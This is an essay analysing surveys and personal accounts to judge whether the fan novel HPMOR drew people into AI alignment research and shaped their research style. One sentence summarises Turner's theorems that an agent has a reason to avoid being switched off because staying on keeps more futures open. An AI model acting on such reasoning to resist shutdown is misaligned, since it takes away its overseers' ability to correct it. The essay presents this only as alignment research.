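A book can be the first thing somebody remembers without having much effect on what they do, so Open Philanthropy measured influence in four ways. It asked people, without prompting, what had increased the good they expected to do compared with others of similar ability and background, and counted how many mentioned each organisation, author or person. It then asked them to pick the four most important factors and received 867 answers, many of them similar to "supportive family". Next it showed them a list of 34 organisations, written works and meeting places connected with effective altruism, and asked how much each had helped or hindered them. Finally,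 it asked which three had helped most.

For the list of 34, Rose converted the answers into points. "Slightly helped" was worth 1, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, and the hindering answers were worth the negatives of these numbers. If someone chose more than one answer, he averaged them. Someone who said that Yudkowsky's writing had helped but also slightly hindered them would add (3 − 1)/2 = 1 point to its total. The choice of numbers matters a good deal, since one person whom a book helped a lot counts as much as ten whom it slightly helped.

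Across the different measures, Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* attributes 60–70% of the reported impact to the listed organisations, 20–30% to written works, and 10–20% to discussion groups and forums. On one measure that also included conversations with particular people, organisations received about 40%, individuals 30%, written works 15%, and groups and forums 10%.

Yudkowsky's works were among the few influences that scored well on all of Rose's measures. The others included 80,000 Hours, local and university EA groups, and the writings of Singer and of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. LessWrong, CFAR and OpenAI scored high on some measures and much lower on others. No influence, including Yudkowsky's works, received more than 10% of the points.

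The low share for writing may partly reflect how early in a career it matters. Suppose HPMOR leads a student to LessWrong, where someone tells her about a CFAR workshop, and a person she meets at the workshop helps her get a job at OpenAI. Each step depended on the one before, but she may say that OpenAI "helped a lot" and that a novel she read at 17 only "slightly helped". OpenAI's high scores came largely from its own employees. An organisation can provide a salary and colleagues for years, which a novel can't do even if it was the reason someone applied.

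A bigger difficulty is that these results don't separate the novel from its author's essays. Open Philanthropy asked people to rate Yudkowsky's Sequences and other writing separately from LessWrong, but it reported no separate score for HPMOR. A reader who admired Harry's speech about heroic responsibility and a reader persuaded only by the essays on AI would both have raised the score for Yudkowsky's works. The essays are at least as likely an explanation as the novel, because they explain why AI might be dangerous and HPMOR doesn't.

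People's answers also shifted with the wording of the question. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when respondents chose from the list, but 13th or 15th when they named influences unaided. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth had been inconsistent. They named an organisation or work among the most important factors in their lives, then chose a different one from the list over it. He suspected that when people were asked whether something had helped them, they sometimes answered the easier question of whether they liked it. Readers who loved HPMOR as teenagers seem especially likely to do that.

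Memory can also distort survey answers. When Open Philanthropy asked respondents the best age to have first encountered these ideas, the typical answer was 16, about four years younger than they had actually been. Many wished they had known about them before choosing what to study. Rose thought this supported working with schools, but he warned that people may remember their younger selves as more receptive than they were. People who recall that a novel set the course of their career may also misremember its influence.

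### The people who aren't in the sample

Respondents were also more critical of rationalist influences than of others. Rose classed ten of the 34 items on the list as rationalist or close to it. When he excluded neutral answers, these items tended to have a lower proportion of positive answers, though some did very well. Respondents also said more often that these items had made it harder for them to do good. Such harm was still rare, with negative answers making up less than 10% of the points for all but a few of the 34 items, and several rationalist items had a large positive effect overall.

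Rethink Priorities reported a similar result from the 2020 EA Survey. Highly engaged respondents were more likely than less engaged ones to say LessWrong had negatively affected their involvement, though they may have spent more time there. More than half of all respondents said none of the listed influences had affected them negatively.

Both surveys questioned people who had stayed in the field, so they don't show that rationalist writing does most of its readers good and annoys only a few. Rose points out that his data are mostly success stories. They include people who were partly put off by something, but almost nobody who was put off completely, because such people wouldn't have been working in the field and wouldn't have been invited.

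Surveys of alignment researchers miss the people HPMOR put off the field, so they can't show its full effect on who joined. In a hypothetical group of 100 machine-learning students who try the book, ten love it and go into alignment research. Thirty can't stand Harry, decide that the field must be full of people like him and work on something else. The other 60 are indifferent. A survey of alignment researchers would reach the ten enthusiasts, who would report that the book had helped them a lot. If the thirty who left were mostly people who liked working in teams, the book would have made the field more solitary without getting a single bad rating. The complaints from people who stayed make it more plausible that others left for the same reasons, but they don't show how many did or what sort of research they would have done.

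Open Philanthropy's survey also covers a narrow period. Open Philanthropy chose people who had come to notice fairly recently but whom its advisers knew well, so Rose thinks most of the influences recorded took effect between 2015 and 2018. That period excludes most of the years when HPMOR was being published and the field was smallest, as well as everyone who became interested in AI safety after using ChatGPT. Surveys that start with readers, such as the one in which Russian olympiad winners rated HPMOR, can at least reach people who read the book and went into other work.

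### What alignment researchers are like

If HPMOR had filled the field with solitary, impatient theorists, the personalities and opinions of alignment researchers might reflect this. In 2024, AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research itself, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who worked on other things. It found the researchers mainly by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible participant.

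AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes alignment researchers who don't much resemble Harry. On the Big Five, a standard set of self-rated personality scales, they were significantly more extraverted than the general population, and also more conscientious, more open to new ideas and more prone to negative emotions. They scored slightly below average in agreeableness, which covers cooperation and sympathy, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Fewer than 15% had a strong taste for risk.

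The researchers surveyed were most enthusiastic about evaluations, which test what AI models can do and whether they behave dangerously, and about interpretability, which studies what goes on inside a model. Theoretical approaches ranked last. AE Studio, which favours some neglected approaches that would probably count as theory, warned readers not to conclude that everyone should give up theory. It suspected that researchers liked empirical work partly because it brings quicker and more prestigious results.

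More than 60% of the researchers supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically, but most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across a very wide range of tasks) within five years. They had wrongly predicted that their colleagues would expect it.

These results count against the idea that alignment research in 2024 consisted mainly of lone theorists. We can learn much less from them about HPMOR's recruits, because AE Studio reported nothing about how its respondents had come to the field. Even if 12 of the 125 had come through the novel and were a full standard deviation less extraverted than everyone else, which is a big difference, they would lower the group's average by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to notice.

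About 60% of the sample had also been in the field for less than two years, and most were under 30, so they were no older than 20 when the last chapter of HPMOR appeared. Respondents who named their employers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and many other places, but none named MIRI. The survey may not have reached anyone at MIRI, the main home of theoretical alignment work, so it is a poor source of evidence about the theorists MIRI hired ten years earlier. The personality scores also need some caution, because effective altruists who took a short Big Five test in 2018 scored lower on extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism than the effective altruists in AE Studio's sample.

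AE Studio did find some connection between temperament and opinions about research. A computer model given only a person's scores on the psychological scales could predict their views on alignment questions better than chance. This makes the proposed mechanism more believable, because a book that attracted a certain kind of person could also have changed which research directions had support, though the finding doesn't show that any book did so.

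Contrary to the usual picture, AE Studio found that people who discount the future more steeply were slightly more favourable to theoretical work (the correlation was 0.19). It estimated each person's discount rate by asking them to choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. In the standard formula, a sum A that arrives after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today, and a higher k means more impatience. With a k of 0.01, $100 in 100 days is worth 100/(1 + 1), or $50, today. AE Studio suggested that people who care less about the future may feel less urgency about alignment and so be more patient with research that won't be useful soon.

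If that is right, researchers who feel more urgency tend to have less taste for theory, whereas the claim about HPMOR is that they arrived with both. But I wouldn't rely much on it, because a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation, AE Studio looked at many possible relationships, and being impatient for money isn't the same as being relaxed about AI.

AE Studio also found that respondents overestimated how highly their colleagues valued intelligence, and underestimated how highly they valued hard work and the ability to collaborate. The mistake was larger among the effective altruists than among the alignment researchers, with the effective altruists overestimating the value placed on intelligence by a factor of about 2.5. If HPMOR, a story about a brilliant child, were the cause, one would expect the alignment researchers to make the larger mistake, since their field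 has closer ties to the rationalist community.

The 2023 LessWrong census measured temperament more directly. Respondents rated how well various labels fitted them on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint. The average was 4.1 for "contrarian" and 3.2 for "bystander", which is roughly what Harry tells Hermione not to be. HPMOR has brought LessWrong more readers than any other source, but the site's users on average rated themselves only moderately contrarian, by their own understanding of the word. Respondents also reported how they had found LessWrong, so someone with the individual answers could check whether those who came through HPMOR rate themselves differently, but the published results give only the totals for each question.

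### The comparison that would test selection

To find out whether fiction brought in people with a different research style, one would need to know whether each researcher arrived through fiction and whether they do theoretical or empirical work. The answers would fill a two-by-two table. The numbers here are invented.

| | Theoretical work | Empirical work |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived through fiction | 26 | 14 |
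| Arrived another way | 56 | 104 |

In this example, 26 of the 40 people who came through fiction do theory (65%), compared with 56 of the 160 others (35%). That looks like strong evidence for either selection or shaping, but the table can't show which.

It could also be neither. Suppose that 80% of everyone who entered the field before 2016 does theory, because there was little else to do, and that only 20% of later arrivals do. Suppose also that 30 of the 40 people who came through fiction arrived early, while HPMOR was appearing or soon afterwards, but only 40 of the 160 others did. Then 26 of the fiction readers do theory (24 early arrivals and 2 later ones), as do 56 of the others (32 early and 24 later). These totals match the table, even though fiction readers are no more likely to do theory than other people who arrived at the same time. A useful survey would therefore have to ask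 when people arrived, and preferably what they had studied, since mathematicians may be more likely both to enjoy HPMOR and to prove theorems.

None of the surveys described here provides enough data to fill the table. The LessWrong census includes questions about HPMOR but doesn't separate theoretical from empirical alignment work. AE Studio asked researchers which approaches they found promising but published no results on how they had entered the field. Open Philanthropy came closest, since it recorded how nearly all of its 217 respondents had entered the field and sorted them by the type of work they seemed likely to do. However, it published the two sets of results separately and kept a fuller version of the report private, partly to protect respondents' privacy.

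Even with the individual answers, the numbers might be too small to support a comparison. In a survey the size of AE Studio's, if 12 of 125 researchers had come through fiction and 6 of those 12 did theory, compared with 28 of the other 113, the proportion doing theory would be twice as high among the fiction readers. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in twenty. Splitting the 12 by year of arrival would leave only a few people in each group.

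## What recruits say the stories did to them

Sonia Joseph, Alex Turner and Neel Nanda all partly credit HPMOR for their interest in AI safety, and all ended up studying real AI models alongside colleagues. Nate Soares, who became president of MIRI, is much closer to the picture of a self-appointed hero who turned to theory. But his promise to himself to save the world predates the publication of Yudkowsky's first chapter of HPMOR by about five years.

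### Three readers who went into alignment

Joseph first read HPMOR at 14 and read it four times in her teens, she told Bloomberg Businessweek (2023). She was ambitious and neurodivergent, and she felt out of place at her suburban high school in Massachusetts. The story "very much appeals to smart outsiders", she said. She looked for Yudkowsky's other writing and became interested in rationalism, which led her to effective altruism.

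Her remark is about who enjoys the book. She already felt like an outsider when she opened it, so her account fits the idea that the book attracts people with a certain temperament better than the idea that it shapes their temperament. The book does seem to have changed where she looked next.

Joseph went on to do collaborative research. On her website, she describes herself as a researcher at Meta and a doctoral candidate at McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. She leads Meta's interpretability community. One of her 2025 papers, written with nine other people, presents Prisma, a free toolkit for looking inside models that process images and video. When a LessWrong user asked about extending such methods to other kinds of data, Joseph answered that this would have to be "a community effort", because research on language models had built on findings from many groups.

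Turner makes the strongest claim for the novel. His *Transcript: "You Should Read HPMOR"* (2021) is the script of a talk to computer science students at Grinnell College, where he graduated in 2016. He gave them the advice he wished he could have given himself in 2012. As a student he wanted a fancy car, although he didn't like driving, and he took a Bible he didn't care about to his dormitory because it seemed wholesome. He told them HPMOR made him see that he should work out for himself what was good, "without asking for permission", and then do it.

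He also says it changed how he thinks about large numbers. No one can feel nine million times as much distress over nine million deaths from hunger as over a brother's death, so he ignores the strength of the feeling and tries to calculate where he can make the most difference. He had taken courses in cognitive psychology that covered the mistakes people make in reasoning, but it hadn't occurred to him to try to make fewer of them until he read about a character who tried.

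Turner is claiming that the book shaped him, since he describes himself before and after reading it. He doesn't give his age when he read it, but he must have started college by then, because he later gave his younger brother, who was about to start college, a set of printed volumes as the gift he wished he had received "at that age". Turner wasn't a regular reader when he read the book, and he credits a slightly addictive personality for getting him through such a long one.

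In 2014 he rolled his eyes at a story about Elon Musk's fear that AI could cause human extinction, and scrolled past it. In 2018 he looked for the best arguments on each side and decided that he had been completely wrong. Those arguments convinced him, not HPMOR. The novel may have made him readier to reopen the question, but he doesn't say so directly. He was also trying to persuade a room of students to read the novel, so he had reason to dwell on its benefits, though he admitted there were other ways to get them.

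By the time of the talk, he was finishing a dissertation on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. His doctoral research included theoretical alignment work, in which he and his co-authors proved theorems about why ideal agents would tend to seek power. Suppose an agent has one possible future if it lets people switch it off and a hundred if it stays on. For most goals, the best of these futures will be one of the hundred, so the agent has a reason to stay on. He then joined a team at Google DeepMind and moved towards experiments on models.

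Nanda is the sort of reader Yudkowsky had in mind when he wrote about recruiting olympiad mathematicians. Nanda was on the British team for the International Mathematical Olympiad and took the hardest pure mathematics courses he could find at Cambridge. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Neel Nanda on What is Going on Inside Neural Networks*, he recalls reading LessWrong and HPMOR when he was "much younger", and says the novel has a very special place in his heart. This reading and his university's effective altruism society got him interested in doing good, though he still nearly went into finance.

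By the end of his degree, Nanda was tired of work that was abstract and, in his words, "fundamentally kind of useless". He had interned at two trading firms, and after graduating in 2020 he gave himself a year to find out what was going on in AI safety. After several more internships, he went to Anthropic to work under Chris Olah on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the methods a neural network has learned.

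One of Nanda's projects shows how an olympiad mathematician can contribute there. He studied a small network that had learned clock arithmetic, in which 11 + 5 = 4 on a twelve-hour clock. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. The network treated each number as a fraction of a turn around a circle, so that 11/12 of a turn followed by 5/12 of a turn made one full turn and 4/12 more. Recognising this took a good knowledge of trigonometry. It also took experiments, because a researcher can easily invent an elegant explanation when something boring is going on. Harry learned much the same lesson from the glowing bat. In Nanda's example, a researcher thinks part of a model responds to a special structure in the text, then finds that it responds the same way to random text.

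Nanda's reasons for doing this work are very different from the heroic responsibility Harry describes to Hermione. He says he likes it partly because he can write a few lines of code and find out within minutes whether an idea is wrong. He also describes himself as risk-averse. He wants a fairly stable career that other people will think is worthwhile, and he warns that impulsive young men tend to throw themselves into wild ideas without checking whether the ideas are terrible. Making friends who worked on AI safety reassured him, since he partly likes to conform, though he admits that it's hard to tell whether a belief is nonsense when everyone around you holds it. In the end, he cared most about finding work he enjoyed and was good at, instead of something abstract and "guilt flavored".

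He has since mentored about 50 people, according to 80,000 Hours. When its interviewer asked how he had achieved so much so young, he said it was mostly luck. He also praised probes, simple programs that researchers train to detect a particular kind of information inside a model. He called them a "really boring technique" that nevertheless works.

Joseph, Turner and Nanda share some of Harry's independence. Turner learned not to ask for permission, Joseph felt like an outsider, and Nanda thinks the world is often wrong about important things and has tried to notice when his wish to fit in gets in the way. But they used this independence mainly to decide which problem to spend their careers on, and they still worked on it with other people.

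Mihály Bárász better fits the claim that HPMOR supplied theorists. Max Harms (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fiction*, names him along with Nanda and Turner as researchers whom HPMOR helped draw into the field. In 2014 Bárász published *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* with Christiano, Yudkowsky and three others. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but if both do it, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The paper uses mathematical logic to design programs that read each other's code and cooperate when they can prove that the other will too. This is pure agent foundations work. Harms's account of HPMOR's influence on Bárász is second-hand, however, so it deserves less weight than Turner's description of his own life.

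### Soares's promise

Parts of the childhood Soares describes in *On saving the world* (2014) resemble HPMOR. He grew up in a village of about 1,200 people. At eight, he asked his priest how he could do something for God, and was puzzled that adults who professed the same faith did so little about it. He was ahead of his year in mathematics, got excellent grades without much effort and became, he says, quite arrogant. He concluded that "if I wanted something done right, I'd have to do it myself."

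At 14 he learned how the United States government worked. He had assumed that very clever people had designed it carefully, and he was appalled by how easily anyone could abuse its loopholes. Nobody he knew seemed to mind. He promised himself that he would save the world, though he didn't expect to manage it. He reasoned that if everyone gives up because the odds are terrible, the one person who could have succeeded never tries. If the chance is one in a million, he writes, there had better be a million people trying. With a million independent attempts at those odds, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, though each person should still expect to fail.

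Soares credits two novels in the essay and never mentions HPMOR. From *The Phantom Tollbooth*, a children's fantasy, he learned that adults who call something impossible mean only that they can't do it. In 2005 a teacher introduced him to *Ishmael*, Daniel Quinn's novel about a gorilla who teaches a man what is wrong with civilisation. Soares came to disagree with most of its ideas, but the book got him to stop thinking about how to repair the government and ask what sort of world he wanted.

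In Max Raskin's *Interview with Nate Soares*, Soares adds a third novel, *Ender's Game*, in which the authorities bring a gifted boy to a space station to save the planet. Soares read it at about 11 and liked seeing children his age with initiative and skills, while he was stuck at school "learning biology for the 17th time". But science fiction, he told Raskin, is "not a big part of my personality". So stories about capable children mattered to him a little, and if HPMOR had come out ten years earlier, he might well have loved it and later credited it for a determination he had anyway.

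At first he decided against studying mathematics because he thought saving the world would require charisma and political connections. He went to college in Washington to study political science but soon switched to economics. For years he worked, mostly alone, on a design for an ideal society. Few people could follow his explanations, and he came to value the handful of friends who could find flaws in his reasoning.

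Soares calls this period dangerous because "there was no feedback loop". Several times he thought an idea was perfect, kept it for months and then found a fatal error. He usually realised that he had half noticed the error earlier and explained it away. He had learned the main weakness of working on theory alone before he knew that alignment research existed. Nanda, by contrast, gets quick feedback because his experiments take minutes.

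He found LessWrong while building a website about clear thinking, because his searches kept turning up Yudkowsky's Sequences, which made his points better than he had. Reading them persuaded him that advanced AI was a more urgent problem than bad government. He then spent months checking this, because he knew he was probably biased towards the first writer who had convinced him. By July 2013 he agreed with MIRI. His passion, he writes, "was not recently kindled, it was merely redirected." To be useful to MIRI, he needed to learn logic and decision theory from textbooks, which he found "joyfully easy" after trying to convert the world to his political ideas.

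Soares felt a sense of personal duty, distrusted institutions and spent years theorising alone without HPMOR. He turned to mathematical logic because MIRI needed people who knew it. If another organisation had persuaded him first, the same temperament might have led him to write policy papers or train models.

### Theorists who came by other routes

Harms is a novelist and an alignment researcher at MIRI, where he has worked out a theoretical proposal for AI that remains willing to accept correction. Although he thinks fiction can be extremely persuasive, he came to the field after stumbling on Yudkowsky's technical work. He grew up reading *Dune*, Frank Herbert's novel of a distant future, and became a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to overcome human limits. But he wonders whether some genetic disposition made him like both, an explanation that most people who tell similar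 stories about their own lives don't consider.

He says several people in AI safety have told him that his novel about an artificial mind, *Crystal Society*, alerted them to the risks. One reader commented that the trilogy it belongs to was a major reason they became concerned about the subject and led them to Nick Bostrom's work, but didn't mention going on to do research.

Some people became interested in AI safety before HPMOR existed. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a long-standing member of the community traces an interest in the subject to the late 1990s and a mailing list called "extropians", where Yudkowsky was already arguing that most people couldn't think coherently about certain subjects. Others took up alignment long after HPMOR had ended, and didn't need it either. A student of logic and philosophy of science at the University of California, Irvine, started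 alignment research because of conversations with an older student, Daniel Herrmann, who talked about it mainly because he found it interesting. Nonfiction can also draw in people with a taste for contrarian ideas just as well as fiction can. Shoshannah Tekofsky, who has a reputation for thinking for herself, started reading about alignment after one of Yudkowsky's essays, a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and was soon proposing her own solutions.

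### People who would rather be Samwise

Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, an intensive care nurse, thought seriously about leaving the rationalist community because of its enthusiasm for heroes. She shared its interest in clear thinking and self-improvement. But she wasn't ambitious and didn't especially want to be, and other members seemed baffled that she wanted to be a nurse. For a long time she thought this was a failure of her own rationality, as she explains in *The Importance of Sidekicks* (Dixon-Luinenburg, 2015).

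Dixon-Luinenburg changed her mind in August 2014. At a CFAR test session, an instructor suggested that people should have an "aura of destiny", which she understood as picturing yourself 25 years from now, having saved the world. She got stuck, and a friend asked whether she could be like Samwise in *The Lord of the Rings*, whose loyalty is the reason Frodo, the hero, succeeds. She felt that she had finally learned what she was and announced that she was looking for a Frodo, whom she had found by the time she published the essay.

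She suspected that the community was driving away many people like her. People had told her, in effect, that she wasn't good enough and owed it to the world to make herself "ambitious, strategic, Slytherin". Others assumed that anyone who wanted a supporting role must be insecure, and would aim to be the protagonist if they believed in themselves.

Her complaint is about the community's habits, and she doesn't blame HPMOR for them, though "Slytherin" was part of its readers' shared vocabulary. She wasn't an alignment researcher, but she had skills that an experimental team needs. In the discussion below the essay, she wished she could bring some rationalists to her intensive care unit to see how nurses cooperate even when they don't like one another. She didn't know how to reproduce that cooperation elsewhere, except by choosing the kind of people who want to be nurses and giving them hard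 but manageable problems.

Yudkowsky replied that he endorsed Dixon-Luinenburg's view and apologised for any part he had played in "causing people to focus too much on the hero thing". He wrote that each hero needs a lot of people who aren't heroes, and that he wanted to tell them they mattered. But he wasn't sure it was his place, because he hadn't made the same sacrifices. He added that it felt to him as though their role ought to be a sacrifice, "only maybe it's not." Even while apologising, he found it hard to believe that somebody might simply prefer the supporting role, which was the misunderstanding Dixon-Luinenburg had written the essay to correct.

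He had encouraged that misunderstanding, for instance in 2013, when he appealed to readers who wanted to be player characters. One commenter remembered another remark of his that seemed to class people like Dixon-Luinenburg as "NPCs", the background characters in a game. She replied that he no longer thought this way, if he ever had, and that he had told her he valued the role.

Many readers recognised themselves in the essay. One man wrote that he loved competing, was ambitious and made a lot of money, but would always choose to be the prince rather than the king, or the campaign manager rather than the candidate. Another reader had daydreamed since childhood about entering a hero's world as second in command. A third wanted to be an expert with full responsibility for one part of a project, leaving the other parts to people who understood them better. Large experiments depend on dividing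 responsibility this way, which Harry's rule does little to explain.

One commenter often took on dull organisational jobs because nobody else would, and thought this was what Yudkowsky really meant by heroic responsibility. The commenter added that, by this standard, Dixon-Luinenburg was the best example they had ever met.

Some people disliked dividing people into heroes and sidekicks. One feared that self-declared heroes would exploit anyone who wanted to serve them, and doubted that there were any real-life Frodos. Another recommended working as an assistant, going home at six and not thinking about work until morning. Sarah Constantin, whom the essay quotes, had already seen part of the danger. She pointed out that Sam isn't blindly loyal and makes sure the mission succeeds even when Frodo is ruining it.

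The most interesting reply tried to explain why rationalists admired heroes so much. If only one person in the Shire cares about destroying the Ring, that person had better be Frodo, because he would set out alone, while Sam would look for somebody to follow. In the commenter's view, many rationalists had spent years knowing nobody who shared their interests and had got used to being the only sane person in the room, so they kept behaving as if they were alone even after they found one another. The commenter suggested judging the community's health by how many contented sidekicks it had.

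This may also apply to alignment research. When the field was tiny, it had few teams to join, so it would have attracted mostly people willing to start alone, whatever they had read. Once AI companies were hiring whole teams, people like Dixon-Luinenburg could join them without first having to take on the problem alone.

### Why these stories don't give percentages

People mainly tell the story of how HPMOR led them to alignment when someone invites them to give a talk, appear on a podcast or speak to a journalist, and researchers at well-known AI companies get more of these invitations than most. The accounts of Joseph, Turner and Nanda therefore don't show that most of HPMOR's recruits do experiments. Suppose 100 people came to alignment through HPMOR, half of them theorists and half experimenters. If two of the theorists and ten of the experimenters have told their stories in public, 83%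 of the public stories will come from experimenters.

The year a recruit arrived matters here, as it does in surveys. Bárász was working with MIRI several years before Turner took up the question in 2018 and Nanda in 2020.

People may also say different things in public and in private. Everyone who publicly told Dixon-Luinenburg that they felt as she did was a woman, but most of the people who emailed her privately to thank her were men. She wondered whether men were more ashamed of wanting to be sidekicks. Another commenter pointed out that most LessWrong readers were men. A reader of Harms's essay thought that serious people are embarrassed to admit that a story changed their lives and would rather credit a scientific paper. If so, some recruits leave HPMOR out of their accounts. Some fans probably also exaggerate its influence.

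Recruitment stories get simpler as people repeat them. Harms writes that people have cited HPMOR as central to getting Nanda involved in AI safety, but in the podcast Nanda mentions it once, together with LessWrong and his university society, and says much more about enjoying the work. Soares warns that his account makes him sound more extreme than he was. He says his plans to save the world were more like an unusual hobby, and that most of his friends would have been surprised to read about them.

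General impressions are no more reliable. *When can Fiction Change the World?* estimates, without data, that "probably half" of LessWrong's users had come from HPMOR's fans, well above the share in the site's 2023 census. A commenter on Harms's essay recalled that a group at CFAR's 2014 reunion looked for questions that would split the participants evenly, and the first one that worked was "Are you here because of HPMOR?" But Harms, who has heard many people explain how they got involved, hasn't noticed a clear lead for either the novel or Yudkowsky's other writing.

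The individual stories still rule out the strongest version of the claim, that people who come through HPMOR can't or won't work in empirical teams. Soares's story shows that the heroic temperament can also develop without HPMOR. To get proportions, someone would have to ask the same questions of everyone on a complete list, such as everyone who worked at MIRI or attended its workshops before 2016 and everyone who joined an AI company's safety team in the same years. The list would have to include people who have since left the field, some of whom might have as much to say about heroes as Dixon-Luinenburg did.

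## What book giveaways and controlled studies can show

A giveaway could show what HPMOR changed better than any memoir, because the organisers decide who gets a copy. They could draw lots among twice as many students as they had books for, and ten years later compare what the winners and losers had done. Two projects set out to give HPMOR to a combined total of more than 2,000 gifted school students, but neither drew lots.

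### The olympiad plan of 2019

The Long-Term Future Fund gives grants to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. According to its report on one round of grants, *April 2019* (2019), Mikhail Yagudin of the group EA Russia asked for $28,000 in early 2019 to give away printed sets of the novel. The books would go to contestants at the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv that year and at the International Mathematical Olympiad in Saint Petersburg in 2020. Yagudin referred to medallists in his application, but he meant all contestants, about 650 students. That allowed $43 for each set of four hardbacks totalling about 2,000 pages.

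Oliver Habryka, a manager of the fund who also ran LessWrong, recommended the plan. He wrote that a substantial number of the best people in his community had entered it through HPMOR and credited the book with much of their approach to working on the long-term future. These people included some of that round's grant recipients and some of the people choosing them. He thought the book showed readers how someone thinks when they form a hypothesis and drop it after its prediction fails. He also liked that its characters care about humanity's future and act on it. He thought Olympiad contestants were an ideal audience because they are very able and haven't yet made big decisions, such as which university to attend.

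Habryka was well placed to know how people had entered the field, but he would seldom have met mathematicians who enjoyed HPMOR and then went into banking. He was more open about the problem with Yagudin's team, whom he didn't know and called the weakest link in the argument.

In the same round, the fund gave $30,000 to Turner, who later told students how much HPMOR had changed him. Habryka praised Turner for tackling parts of the alignment problem before finishing the usual background reading, and hoped others would do the same. But he doubted that Turner's research, which tried to measure and limit an AI's impact on the world, would solve the central problems. A funder could therefore reward the independence that HPMOR celebrates without agreeing with the recipient's choice of problems, though Habryka said he probably wouldn't have recommended the grant if researchers he trusted hadn't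 been excited about it.

On the EA Forum, where Habryka answered questions, one critic objected that the book giveaway didn't meet effective altruism's own standard of choosing projects by evidence and careful analysis. The critic argued that HPMOR says little about effective altruism, while other books explain it directly for less than $43 and a link to a Peter Singer talk is free. If the aim was to teach reasoning, the critic added, olympiad contestants needed it least. The critic also worried that a newcomer who saw $28,000 spent on Harry Potter fan fiction might conclude that effective altruists were no more rigorous than any other charity.

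Habryka replied that grant-makers should back whatever they think will work best, even if their evidence is hard to communicate, and then explain themselves as fully as they can. He didn't want the books to recruit teenagers to effective altruism, and thought it would be wrong to try. He had seen courses that taught reasoning to olympiad winners, and was confident that the winners still lacked skills the novel could teach. He also pointed out that some of the competitions' organisers had read HPMOR and liked it, so they would be glad to hand it out and probably wouldn't accept the alternatives.

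That last point answers the objection about cheaper books, but not the one about evidence. The aims were also less separate than Habryka suggested. The application proposed adding a CFAR leaflet about effective altruism and rationality, which Yagudin hoped would help make up for how little the novel says on the subject. He hadn't approached the competitions' organisers as an effective altruist, because he was wary of risking the movement's reputation.

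### The summer programmes

Yagudin and Habryka expected interested readers to go on to SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, or its European counterpart, ESPR, which both teach reasoning skills to mathematically gifted teenagers. When asked why the fund favoured mathematics over science and engineering competitions, Habryka gave these programmes as one reason, because other olympiads had nothing similar to offer an inspired reader. He added that mathematical skill seemed especially relevant to technical problems in AI alignment.

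That choice could have made the field more theoretical even if nobody had read the book. Young mathematicians tend to be good at proving theorems, and someone reading a later survey could easily credit the novel with a preference for theory that came from the choice of competition.

At SPARC events, Habryka saw a lot of altruism and ambition, and students who readily helped one another, so the programmes don't seem to have trained students to be solitary. A teenager who had sat alone in his bedroom reading about Harry and then went to SPARC would have spent part of the summer among friendly people who shared his interests.

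This makes it harder to say what effect the book had, since a student who received HPMOR and attended ESPR might have applied anyway. Organisers could have separated the two influences by randomly assigning students to get the book, an invitation to apply, both or neither. If the book mattered mainly as a way into the programmes, it would have made little difference to students who didn't get an invitation.

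### A small experiment that nobody ran

Participants in the forum discussion came close to proposing a real trial. Several thought four hardbacks would intimidate students and preferred a booklet of the opening chapters. Habryka thought a full set would feel more like a prize. He had lent his own printed copy to at least five people, and guessed that perhaps one of them would have read the story if he had sent a link or lent only the first few chapters. Another participant suggested trying both formats. Yagudin answered that he had no time to experiment before Kyiv but more than enough before Saint Petersburg.

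If the organisers had given booklets to a random half of the contestants in Saint Petersburg and full sets to the rest, the test would have cost less than the original plan. They would have compared two ways of giving the novel and learned nothing about students who got neither, but they would have found out how many people finish such a long book when they win it as a prize. Any estimate of the novel's effect on careers depends on that number.

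The fund never paid for the books. Its managers had recommended the grant, but a private donor stepped in while the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve payments, was still deciding. The pandemic moved the 2020 olympiad online, as the IMO Foundation's *Virtual IMO 2021* confirms. Mikhail Samin, who ran the second giveaway, later wrote that the olympiad was cancelled and that Yagudin should have returned most of the money. The organisers could still post prizes, and in IMO 2020's *Important information about the winners of the Mariam Mirzakhani awards* (2020) they promised to mail the winners of one award a commemorative book about Saint Petersburg.

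Habryka had said that the fund should see how this giveaway turned out before paying for books at other competitions. The Long-Term Future Fund's account of the grant ends with the private donor and reports no results, which would have been hard to gather later. For *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, an outside review of the fund's early grants, Sempere (2021) relied on public information and did not contact grantees directly, partly to keep costs down. That method can work for a researcher who has promised a paper, but it can't show whether a seventeen-year-old in Kyiv started reading the book.

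### Samin's Russian giveaway

Habryka had been reassured to hear that Yagudin was coordinating with the team behind a successful Russian printing of HPMOR. Samin, who led that team, says the claim was false. Samin's project began with a crowdfunding campaign that he describes as the most funded in Russian history. It printed 21,000 three-volume copies, about 11,000 of which went to backers. He now runs two small AI safety nonprofits and has donated more than $60,000 to MIRI, so he isn't a neutral observer of what the book achieves.

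Samin set out his plan for the remaining copies in *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*. Olympiad winners would read the novel, pass it on to friends and pick up values close to those of effective altruism. They would then receive emails with careers advice and introductions to particular causes. He began sending books to winners in December 2022. About 250 of the first 400 recipients also asked for *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's nonfiction book about controlling AI. Any of them who later go into alignment research will have received an explicit argument for it in the same parcel as the novel.

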